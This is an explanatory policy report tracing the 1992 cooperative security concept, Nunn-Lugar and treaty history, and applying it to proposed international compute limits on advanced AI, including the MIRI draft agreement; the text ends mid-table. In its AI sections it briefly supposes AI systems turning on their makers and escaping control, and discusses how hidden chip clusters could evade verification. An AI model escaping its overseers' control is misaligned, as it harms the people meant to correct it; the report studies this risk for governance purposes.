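# Cooperative security as a frame for international limits on advanced AI

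## The 1992 study and what it meant by cooperative security

Cooperative security is a principle for preventing war. States agree to limit the military capabilities that threaten one another, jointly verify compliance, and rely more on consent than on threats to maintain the arrangement. American defence scholars developed the idea in the early 1990s with tanks, missiles and nuclear warheads in mind. Current proposals for international limits on advanced AI share much of its substance but seldom use the term.

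The central text is *A New Concept of Cooperative Security* (Carter, Perry and Steinbruner, 1992), a 65-page study for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Ashton Carter was a nuclear policy analyst at Harvard, William Perry worked on defence questions at Stanford, and John Steinbruner ran foreign policy studies at Brookings. Perry became US secretary of defense in 1994, and Carter took the same post in 2015.

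The 1992 study addressed the weapons left behind when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Cooperative Engagement* (1994), Soviet nuclear weapons were still in fourteen of the fifteen former republics in 1992, and outsiders could not be sure how firm central control over them was. Steinbruner later described Russia's other burdens in the *Cooperative Security* entry of the International Encyclopedia of Political Science. The country's shrinking economy could not support the troops returning from East Central Europe, and its nuclear forces still confronted American ones that kept improving. Weapons technology was also spreading. According to Carnegie Quarterly, well over a dozen states could build ballistic or cruise missiles, and as many as fifty reportedly had the technical base to develop nuclear weapons.

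Military superiority offered little help with these problems. A rival army was falling apart, and Steinbruner told Stork and Sadowski (1992) in *Making War Difficult*, "You cannot deal with that by confronting it." He argued that the republics holding Soviet warheads would not give them up gracefully unless Russia also made cuts, and that Russian cuts depended to some extent on American ones.

The idea was a few years older than the 1992 study. Late in the Cold War, Soviet forces in East Central Europe stood ready to occupy Western Europe if war came. Western analysts began to concede that this posture might reflect a defensive aim, shaped by the memory of the Second World War. If so, each side could accept the other's right to defend its territory, and both could restrict the kinds of operation that make a surprise attack possible. Kelleher (2012), in *Cooperative Security in Europe*, also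 identifies a European source, the "common security" that the Palme Commission promoted in the 1980s.

Money and attention from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, turned this into a programme. In the autumn of 1991 its president, David Hamburg, and Senator Sam Nunn of Georgia convened a series of meetings on the future of international security. The meetings also helped to start the Nunn-Lugar programme for securing Soviet weapons. Steinbruner describes one of the meetings in *Contending Presumptions*, the first chapter of his *Principles of Global Security* (2000). A participant argued that nobody could control proliferation without changing how the major powers handled security in general. Nunn answered that human nature and all of history were against the argument, and asked, "What have you got going for you?"

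Carnegie later funded work at Brookings, Stanford and Harvard. Thirty-eight scholars attended the third of five working sessions in April 1992, according to Stanford News Service's *Cooperative security is cheaper, more secure, scholars say*. They hoped to match the influence of George Kennan's 1947 article, which laid the ground for the policy of containing the Soviet Union. In 1994 the wider group published *Global Engagement*, a 593-page volume edited by Janne Nolan of Brookings. Much of the detail below, which the short study only outlined, comes from that volume and from the authors' talks and interviews.

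### The definition and the parts of the scheme

In the definition Kelleher quotes, Carter, Perry and Steinbruner wrote that cooperative security arrangements exist to prevent war, and do so primarily by "preventing the means for successful aggression from being assembled". States that would otherwise feel threatened then have no need to make preparations of their own. The definition is about capability, leaves open what any government intends, and names no enemy.

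In a hypothetical case, two neighbouring states, A and B, each keep an armoured force strong enough to overrun the other. Neither wants a war, but each can see only the other's tanks, not its intentions, so both buy more tanks. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of this trap in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He observed that, without an international sovereign, even states content with things as they are have trouble reaching goals they know they share.

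Under cooperative security, states would start by accepting that the defence of national territory is the only legitimate purpose of national armed forces. This principle is hard to turn into rules because the same tanks can defend territory or invade it. The Carnegie group therefore looked at how many weapons a state has, where it keeps them and how it moves them. For example, a state could keep armoured forces but could not mass them near the border.

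One yardstick was density, which Steinbruner explained to Stork and Sadowski as military power relative to the territory a state has to defend. Suppose state A covers 50,000 square kilometres, state B covers 200,000, and the agreed density is one tank per 100 square kilometres. A may have 500 tanks and B 2,000. Both get the same protection per square kilometre, but B could still gather its 2,000 tanks against A's 500, so a density rule also needs a rule against concentrating forces.

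Steinbruner faced a concrete case of the problem when his interviewers asked about the Middle East. Israel is small and densely armed, and most Arab states are large. He conceded that Israel would never accept the results of a common density rule, and that using Israel's own level as the standard would lock in its superiority. He had no formula that would satisfy everyone, but he thought governments could probably design the arrangements once they accepted the principle, which makes the political decision much more important than the technical design.

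The next part is transparency. A and B would report their forces, exchange information about them and allow independent checks. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Antonia and Abram Chayes, who wrote on compliance for the 1994 volume, expected this to show states that keep the rules that nobody is taking advantage of them. States tempted to cheat would know that others would notice, and a state that departed from the rules would have to explain itself to the rest.

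Self-reporting is worth little without verification, the inspections, monitoring and data exchange that parties use to check that others are keeping an agreement. When the study was written, there was a working example in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had negotiated. It set ceilings on tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, attack helicopters and combat aircraft. Members declared a baseline and updated it every year, and mixed-nationality teams with common training carried out inspections, some without notice. Kelleher put the total at nearly 6,000 inspections by 2012. In the invented case, B's officers could turn up at one of A's depots and count the equipment there.

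Control also had to cover weapons and materials that no army had yet deployed. Steinbruner wanted governments to work together on higher standards of custody for nuclear warheads and the explosive isotopes inside them. On exports, Western governments had long refused to sell sensitive technology to states they distrusted. The Carnegie group thought this policy of denial was failing, partly because governments enforced it badly and unevenly, and partly because more and more countries could develop the technology themselves. The group preferred a system of disclosure, in which buyers and sellers would declare what changed hands, from source to final use, and inspectors would check the declarations. One suggestion, in a companion release from Stanford News Service, was to put encoded labels on weapons components, or even on all manufactured products. If one party bought targeting sensors, another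 could find out where they ended up, and a buyer who cheated would lose access to trade or trade credits.

If A invaded anyway, the scheme provided for sanctions and, as a last resort, coordinated military action. Perry described the military side in his chapter for the 1994 volume. Posen and Ross (1996), in *Competing Visions for U.S. Grand Strategy*, quote him as saying that a few countries, including the United States, must keep some forces beyond what they need for territorial defence and lend them to multinational operations. The United States would contribute the mix it had just used to win the 1991 Gulf War: command and intelligence systems, the means to suppress air defences, and precision-guided munitions. A coalition would use these weapons to stop A's forces if they crossed the border.

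The multinational force fits least well with the rest of the proposal, because it leaves a few states with the military reach that all the others give up. The study itself warns (p. 51, quoted by Posen and Ross) that countries facing a strike capability they could not match might turn to chemical weapons as a counterweight. The Chayeses made a related point about fairness, arguing that the project would fail if "more than half the world feels threatened and victimized". They also doubted that force could hold the system together. With no central authority, and with every state's freedom to use force restricted, they expected members to comply only as long as the limits suited their own security and others were visibly keeping them.

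### A web to "thicken and unify"

Carter, Perry and Steinbruner argued that the world's military establishments already operated inside a large web of internationally sanctioned restraints on how they equipped themselves and what they did in peacetime. They used "cooperative security" to mean an effort to "thicken and unify this web" (pp. 8–9, quoted in Posen and Ross), rather than one grand treaty for governments to sign.

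Carter and colleagues named CFE and two other treaties as containing important parts of the scheme. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and never build more. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut long-range nuclear forces and required the parties to declare their missile inventories. They also promised not to obstruct, beyond specified limits, the surveillance systems that each used to check the other's declaration. Other parts of the scheme were emerging as Carter and colleagues wrote, such as the Open Skies Treaty of March 1992, which let member states fly camera-carrying aircraft over one another's territory and share the pictures.

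Carter and colleagues noted that, except for those on American and former Soviet strategic forces, the arrangements applied only to Europe, and even there nobody had developed them systematically. Thickening the web would mean more limits and more inspection in more places. Unifying it would mean making the rules on tanks, missiles, exports and exercises, which separate diplomats had negotiated for separate reasons, work as parts of one system.

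Steinbruner expected cooperative security to extend to different regions in sequence. Russia had forces in both Europe and Asia, so an arrangement that dealt with them would have to include Asia, where India and Pakistan might join. The Middle East would come late. He told Stork and Sadowski that a period of political accommodation had preceded the CFE treaty in Europe, but that Arab and Israeli governments would have to reach one through the arrangement itself, which was harder. His colleagues were no more hopeful about speed. James Shear, writing on global institutions in the 1994 volume, called the full version "far too radical by contemporary standards to be achieved quickly".

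The United States had no military equal, but it had two reasons to agree to cooperative security. The first was cost. Steinbruner and William Kaufmann had already argued in 1991 that regulated forces are more efficient than unregulated competition because they reduce uncertainty. A state that knows what forces its neighbours have can stop paying for protection against forces they might have. The second reason was that American strength could not stop the spread of advanced conventional weapons. Stanford News Service reported that participants at the Stanford meeting thought the country was already vulnerable to certain strikes by much weaker enemies.

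### How it differs from deterrence, collective security and arms control

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that would make the act not worth doing. In the invented case, A keeps its armoured force and warns B that an invasion would bring a ruinous counterattack. This may well work, even for decades. But both forces stay in place, each looks like preparation for an attack, and a false alarm could set them moving.

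Reassurance means using visible restraint to show a rival that one is not preparing to attack or dominate it. For example, one state pulls its armoured forces back from the border, and the other state's inspectors confirm that they have gone. In *Contending Presumptions*, Steinbruner contrasts this continuous documentation of restraint with the continuous presentation of a threat.

Collective security is a promise by all members of a group to act together against any member that attacks another. The League of Nations and the United Nations both rest on it. Members can keep every tank they own. The example Steinbruner gave Stork and Sadowski was the international response after Iraq seized Kuwait. Cooperative security is meant to act earlier, "upstream", like a dam that holds back the water so that nobody needs dikes around the house. In the 1992 study's own comparison, which Kelleher quotes,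 the two ideas differ "as preventive medicine differs from acute care". They can coexist, and the multinational force is in effect collective security held in reserve. Posen and Ross, who went on to criticise the whole strategy, treat cooperative security as an attempt to repair collective security.

Members of a collective defence pact promise to defend one another against attack from outside the group, as NATO's founders did in 1949. If states A and B formed such a pact against a third state, C, it would do nothing about the tanks they have pointed at each other, and it might give both of them a reason to buy more.

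Cooperative security most closely resembles ordinary arms control. Under an ordinary arms control treaty, two states could each accept a cap of 1,000 tanks and remain enemies. *Renovating Arms Control through Reassurance* (Steinbruner, 2000) explains that the American and Soviet nuclear agreements were like this. Negotiators presumed that the hostility would last, and both governments understood that the treaties protected each side's ability to retaliate. Cooperative security also uses ceilings and inspectors, but it has the more demanding aim of leaving neither side able to invade, and its rules cover deployments, procurement and daily operations as well as totals. The distinction is not sharp, though. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) was an arms control treaty, and it was also Steinbruner's best example of cooperative security.

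The scheme still relies partly on deterrence. If A knows that a coalition with American precision weapons will answer an invasion, that threat helps deter A from invading. Steinbruner also expected nuclear weapons to stay deployed indefinitely and to go on deterring, although he wanted them off alert, in a condition that the parties could verify jointly. He and his co-authors wanted to change what states rely on first. Members would seek protection "primarily in a cooperative arrangement, not primarily in unilateral action", as he told Stork and Sadowski, and he admitted that this would take a major revolution in attitude.

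### Broader uses of the term

Other writers soon broadened the term. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, used it in 1994 for a general style of diplomacy that prefers consultation to confrontation and openness to secrecy. In *Cooperative Security* (Cohen and Mihalka 2001), Richard Cohen described a model of four concentric rings. The innermost is the security of individual people, which means human rights. Collective security and collective defence come next, and the outermost ring is actively promoting stability in neighbouring regions, by military means if necessary. Cohen concluded that only NATO worked effectively in all four. His co-author, Michael Mihalka, disagreed on membership, arguing that states without common values can also practise cooperative security.

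From here on, this report uses "cooperative security" in the 1992 study's narrower sense, to mean preventing threats through agreed and mutually verified limits on military capabilities, relying more on consent than on coercion. Evans's usage covers almost any patient diplomacy. Cohen's requires members to share liberal democratic values, which would exclude most of the rivals whose forces Carter, Perry and Steinbruner wanted to limit.

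## What became of the idea, and the case against it

The Carnegie project's most concrete result, the Nunn-Lugar program, began with an amendment Congress passed in November 1991. Brookings published *A New Concept of Cooperative Security* about a year later, so the study cannot have inspired the amendment. Carter contributed to both. That November, he gave Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar of Indiana a report on the dangers of the Soviet arsenal and what to do about them, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Celebrating the 25th Anniversary of the Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2016).

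### Nunn-Lugar and Project Sapphire

The amendment let the Pentagon spend $400 million of its own budget on helping the Soviet Union and its successors destroy weapons, move and store them safely, and set up verifiable safeguards against their spread. *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (Woolf, 2008) describes how the aid worked in practice. The United States first had to negotiate an "umbrella agreement" on the legal status of American staff and the customs rules for equipment with each of the four states with nuclear weapons on their soil (Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan). Mistrust, Russian secrecy and poor coordination in Washington slowed the work, and the Pentagon spent little of the first year's money in that year. Work began with transport and storage, because the governments found those easier to agree on than destruction. The Pentagon supplied storage containers,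 safer railcars and armoured blankets for warheads in transit. It also helped the recipients eliminate the missiles, silos and submarines they had to give up under START.

In the International Encyclopedia of Political Science, Steinbruner put American aid from 1991 to 2007 at about $1.8 billion and the number of jointly deactivated delivery systems at about 2,500. The delivery-system figure is close to the total of 2,416 from the official counts in Bellona's *Arctic Frontiers* (2008): 724 land-based intercontinental missiles, 631 submarine-launched missiles, 155 bombers and 906 nuclear air-to-surface missiles. The aid figure is far too low for the programme as a whole. Woolf's annual figures add up to about $6.5 billion authorised for the Pentagon's share alone for fiscal years 1992 to 2007, and Congress appropriated nearly $10 billion including the Energy and State Departments' programmes.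 Steinbruner may have counted only the money for dismantling delivery systems, but he gives no breakdown.

By May 2013 the programme had deactivated 7,616 of roughly 13,300 warheads, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013). Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which had inherited the world's third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals, gave up all their warheads. Moscow had already promised many of these cuts under START, so American money does not deserve credit for all of them. But the programme paid for work the successor states could hardly afford, and brought American specialists into places that had been closed to them.

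Project Sapphire, which removed highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, shows what this cooperation could do. The National Security Archive (2014) recounts from declassified documents that a Soviet submarine project had left more than half a tonne of the material at a metallurgical plant near Ust-Kamenogorsk. Tests showed that about 90 per cent of it was uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. According to Kazakh accounts in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*, President Nursultan Nazarbayev initiated the removal with Russia's full knowledge.

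Three American C-5 transport aircraft reached the city on 9 and 10 October 1994. The team found uranium in metal chunks, oxide pellets, beryllium-alloy fuel rods and contaminated graphite, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *After Action Report*. Its 31 members worked twelve-hour shifts, six days a week, for four weeks. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they arrived before sunrise and left after sunset so that nobody in the town would notice, and they packed the uranium into 400 containers. Kassenova's *Project Sapphire* (2022) describes how the trucks slid on black ice on their way to the airport at three in the morning. The 581 kilograms of uranium went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

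Kazakhstan consented to the operation, Russia knew about it, and the uranium ended up under better guard, but such operations did not become routine. In *After the Cold War* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), a review of Carter and Perry's later book, William Potter blames the fight the operation caused among agencies in Washington. He argues that officials' reluctance to go through that again largely explains why they did not move at once to collect bomb-grade material from other sites in Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Ukraine. By April 1998, at least one cache had disappeared from Sukhumi, in a breakaway part of Georgia.

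Sapphire also shows how far Nunn-Lugar was from the full scheme. The United States paid, and its specialists handled other countries' material, but the United States accepted no new limit on its own forces in return. The main agreement with Russia expired in June 2013, and cooperation there nearly stopped afterward, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*.

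### Why the wider change did not follow

Steinbruner thought nuclear forces on alert were the main obstacle to cooperative security. The United States had reduced its arsenal but kept enough weapons ready for immediate launch to devastate Russia and threaten its retaliatory forces. The two countries could help each other guard surplus warheads, but neither would open up the forces it still relied on against the other.

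Steinbruner (2010), in *Security Policy and the Question of Fundamental Change*, adds two causes. NATO expanded eastwards despite assurances that he says Russia had received when Germany reunified, and nobody considered Russia eligible to join. What those assurances amounted to is still in dispute. Russian leaders could conclude that the West would treat them as a potential enemy indefinitely. Potter had argued ten years earlier that enlargement may have done more than any other event to make Moscow doubt the value of working with Washington against proliferation. Carter and Perry had themselves wanted NATO to expand more slowly, but lost that argument inside the Clinton administration in 1995.

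The other cause was preemption, or attacking first because an enemy seems about to attack. After September 2001 the Bush administration said it would consider preemption against hostile states seeking weapons of mass destruction, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq. Preemption depends on judging what another government intends, and the 1992 definition was meant to make that judgement unnecessary. Steinbruner pointed out that a first strike on a country with purely defensive aims is itself aggression.

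By the end of the 1990s Carter and Perry had moved on to "preventive defense", which they set out in a 1999 book of that name and a Hoover Institution essay. They sorted threats into three lists. The A list was for threats to American survival, and it was empty. The B list included Iraq and North Korea, and the C list included Bosnia, Rwanda and similar crises. Preventive defense was meant to keep the A list empty by dealing early with five dangers: a Russia that collapsed into chaos and aggression as Weimar Germany had, loose nuclear weapons, a hostile China, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and catastrophic terrorism. Potter considers this largely an extension of the 1992 thesis. It still emphasizes prevention and treats Nunn-Lugar as the best tool for it. But Carter and Perry now described a strategy for one country, which would try to influence others and keep a dominant military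 in case that failed. Limits that would bind the United States along with everyone else were no longer central.

Meanwhile, Russia and the United States withdrew from several of the existing treaties. Russia suspended its part in the CFE treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty banned, and from Open Skies in 2020. Russia left Open Skies a year later. That left New START, the 2010 successor to START, which allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections at short notice. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Moscow halted them in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, according to To Vima's *New START Nuclear Treaty Set to Expire Raising Global Concerns*. The limits lasted longer than the inspections, and Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*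 quotes an American assessment, made "with high confidence", that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above them.

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if Washington did the same. Donald Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than half a century, the Associated Press reported. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister,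 Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying a formal dialogue would begin, Kommersant (2026) reported.

### The objections of Posen and Ross

Barry Posen and Andrew Ross had expected cooperative security to run into trouble when they compared it with three other strategies open to the United States in a 1996 article, though Ross was sympathetic to it. The programme they had in mind was broader than the 1992 definition and included humanitarian intervention and the spread of democracy. They also report that the Clinton administration saw NATO enlargement partly as an extension of cooperative security, which complicates Steinbruner's claim that enlargement held the idea back.

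Posen and Ross considered the belief that peace is indivisible central to cooperative security. According to this belief, a war anywhere endangers everyone, because fighting spreads and because one use of chemical or nuclear weapons makes the next more likely. They doubted that governments would act on it. Democracies would have to persuade voters to risk soldiers' lives in distant wars for the common good ("armed altruism"), and some members would leave the fighting to others. For example, they thought America's NATO allies were unlikely ever to fight China over Taiwan.

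Steinbruner answered that under globalisation, trade and finance cross every border and depend on basic legal order, so civil violence and terrorism in one country threaten the economic interests of all. This gives countries a reason to care about distant disorder, but it hardly justifies sending an army. Defenders can make a better reply, that most of the 1992 scheme does not need the premise. Only the multinational force requires countries to fight for strangers. Two neighbours can limit and inspect each other's tanks whatever they think about wars elsewhere.

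Advocates also expected little rivalry among the great powers, most of which were democracies or seemed to be becoming democracies. Posen and Ross replied that a government will still ask whether cooperating leaves it weaker relative to its possible rivals, including its partners. Steinbruner went further than other advocates, arguing that states now competed for investment and terms of trade more than for territory, and that no other country was matching American spending on traditional military power. He saw the pressing dangers as scattered violence and, in the longer term, ecological catastrophe, neither of which an army can deter. He added that many supposed enemies were only reacting to American power. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 counts heavily against his view of territory. Even if NATO enlargement helped to provoke the invasion, as he could have argued, a great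 power had gone to war for land. His point about ecological danger does not depend on Russia's conduct.

Posen and Ross questioned whether institutions could make a promise to resist aggression believable. They pointed out that the United States had opposed the Soviet Union for decades, in a contest with only two main players, yet Soviet leaders kept testing it outside Europe. A new system facing a series of different aggressors would have to prove itself in several wars over many years, and public support might not last that long. It would also need larger American forces than its advocates had budgeted for. The advocates answered that they would extend the existing web of restraints gradually. One case from the mid-1990s was encouraging. Iraq moved two elite divisions towards Kuwait, then pulled them back after the United States and Britain, supported by a UN resolution, threatened to attack.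 But as Steinbruner noted, hardly anyone doubted Saddam Hussein's intentions after his earlier invasion. A less obvious aggressor would have divided the members.

The last objection was that cooperative security asks too much of arms control. Posen and Ross judged its record on proliferation to be mixed, and verification and especially enforcement to be weak. The open world economy that most advocates wanted would also spread the means of making weapons. A determined state would get them, and the members would have to fight more often than they had been told. Defenders can point to the CFE inspections and the three countries that gave up the nuclear weapons on their soil. Both are real achievements, but both depended on governments that wanted to comply. The critics were right about enforcement. When Moscow stopped New START inspections in 2023, nobody could make it let the inspectors back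 in.

### When cooperation worked, and when it stopped

In the 1990s the United States and Russia both had reason to fear that someone would steal or sell a Soviet warhead. Russia was short of money, and the United States could pay. The work dealt with objects that could be counted and cut up, and START had already settled how many missiles had to be eliminated, so most projects did not reopen the question of which side would end up stronger. A commission under Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin gave the work high-level backing and identified many of the projects. Disputes over access delayed the work but did not end it. For example, warhead shipments stopped for about six months in 2004 and 2005 while the two governments argued over transparency, and then resumed.

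The programme's success removed some of these conditions. By 2013 it had finished much of its work on retired delivery systems and warhead storage in Russia, leaving mostly the forces that each side intended to keep, and trust was already falling. Governments also made talks about weapons depend on other disputes. Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine, and Beijing did not follow up a November 2023 meeting on nuclear arms control because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

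The number of parties changed too. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cites the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as key reasons New START lapsed without a successor. The Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, to just over 600 warheads. China argues that its arsenal is still far too small for it to join the United States and Russia in reductions, and it has never accepted a treaty limit on its strategic nuclear forces.

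## What agreed limits on advanced AI would involve

None of the leading proposals for international limits on AI appears to name the 1992 study. They draw comparisons with nuclear arms control, nonproliferation or the wartime alliance against Hitler. The closest link is in *The Coalition* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The essay mentions the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme that Nunn and Lugar began, but not the study or its authors. The parallels with the 1992 scheme below are therefore this report's own.

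### The argument in four premises

The case for treating advanced AI as a problem of cooperative security needs four premises:

1. Some AI capabilities threaten every state, including the one that builds them.
2. Each state would accept restraint if it could be confident that the others did.
3. States can check one another's restraint well enough to have that confidence.
4. Preventing these capabilities is better than responding once they exist.

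If all four hold, governments have reason to agree on limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and to verify those limits together.

Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, might turn on the state that owns it, which gives even the leading state a reason for restraint that it never had with tanks. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a nuclear warhead is extremely unlikely to go off on its owner, but he thinks that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on their makers. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds that the few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it to seize power in their own country.

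Others doubt that AI would upset the military balance. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that human-level AI will not overturn the mutual vulnerability that nuclear weapons create. If he is right, the loser of an AI race could still deter an attack, so states would have less to fear from a rival's AI and less to gain from winning. They would still risk losing control of their own systems.

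The case for prevention depends on how hard the damage would be to undo. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could probably survive AI-enabled cyberattacks, mass unemployment or even wars, but not a superintelligence with goals of its own. It also points out that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once one exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another. The usual alternative is to let development continue and build defences. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may stay much cheaper than the defence against them. That is plausible, but it is a clearer argument for preventing a few capabilities than for stopping general progress.

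Katzke and Futerman expect the huge data centres needed for a superintelligence project to be visible from outside, which would help countries check each other's restraint. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate.

### When restraint pays

Whether states would hold back if others did the same depends on what they think a race is worth. Suppose governments A and B each choose either to race to build superintelligence or to hold back. A's payoffs below are invented for illustration, and B's mirror them.

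| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is then worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is the better choice for A when 4p is greater than p + 2, that is, when p is above 2/3. If A thinks B is only 50% likely to hold back, A will race, since racing is worth 2.5 on average and holding back is worth 2, even though both governments would prefer that neither raced.

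Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think it describes the contest between the United States and China better than a race does. They see avoiding shared mistakes, such as a spiral of escalation that starts when one side overestimates the other, as part of what the two countries would gain by cooperating.

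If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, A's expected payoff is 3p + 2 from racing and 4p from holding back, where p is the probability that B holds back. Racing is worth more for any possible p, so A races. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the model used in Abraham, Kavner and Moon's RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

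The choice between 3 and 5 depends largely on a judgement about safety. Suppose sole possession of a superintelligence is worth 5 if it stays under control and 0 if it does not, the same as being beaten to it. With a 40 per cent chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 3. With a 10 per cent chance, close to the risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts, it is worth 4.5, and A still races. On these numbers, A races if the chance of losing control is below 20 per cent and holds back if it is above. A government that considers extinction much worse than defeat would hold back at a lower risk.

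Katzke and Futerman put the value of restraint much higher. They start from the beliefs of racing advocates that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, they argue, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished. They also argue that AI would have to improve extremely fast to confer such an advantage, and that builders are most likely to lose control of AI when it improves fast. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. With these numbers, restraint has the higher expected payoff whenever the rival is more than 1/9 likely to hold back.

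A government might race to build advanced AI despite the danger. For example, it might see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own AI, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it put China's chance at 5 per cent instead, it would hold back. Inspections can change that estimate without changing what either side wants.

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the chair in ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions, but leaves open whether those conditions exist today.

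Restraint can hold even when racing alone is worth 5, if cheating is likely enough to be caught. Suppose B honours a deal and A considers breaking it. With probability d, B finds out, both go back to racing, and A gets 2. Otherwise A gets 5. On average, cheating is worth 5(1 − d) + 2d, or 5 − 3d. Honouring the deal is worth 4, so A does better to honour it when d is above 1/3.

That is a modest requirement, but it assumes that B catches A before the secret work has produced a lead. If A keeps a head start that makes being caught worth 3, d must be above 1/2. If being caught is still worth 4, no detection rate is high enough. The threshold also rises with the value A places on sole possession. If that value is 20, d must be above 8/9. Katzke and Futerman say verification could be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. This is true in their trust dilemma,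 but a government that believes in a decisive advantage and trusts its own engineers does not face that dilemma. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, therefore wants shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust.

The example also treats A and B as equals. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If mutual restraint is worth only 2.5 to the state that is behind, racing is its better choice even in the original table. Salib proposes that Washington be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal in which both sides pace their AI development. That might work, but the arrangement would start with coercion, and the Chayeses expected members to comply only as long as the limits suited them.

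### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal is the draft by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. It would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. Many of its limits apply to compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step.

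The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train a new model on the scale of either. People could continue to use existing models.

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they would take two to four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, depending on numerical precision, so one hidden cluster just under the limit could not quickly break the training ceiling. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for existing chips using supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.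 At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips to tell whether a data centre was running old models or training a new one.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms can make up for missing chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without telling anyone. A single invention can also cut the requirement suddenly, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did by about sevenfold. The agreement would therefore prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification, but exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands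 of people have the skills for the prohibited research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblower programmes.

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern MIRI's proposed agreement. States outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Violators would face diplomacy and sanctions first, then measures to disrupt their projects. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 deterrence proposal, relies mainly on the threat of sabotage, which MIRI would use only if diplomacy and sanctions failed. Katzke and Futerman expect little need for enforcement because they think no rational state would want to restart the race.

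| Part | 1992 scheme | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate activity | Defence of national territory | Use of existing models, specialised AI |
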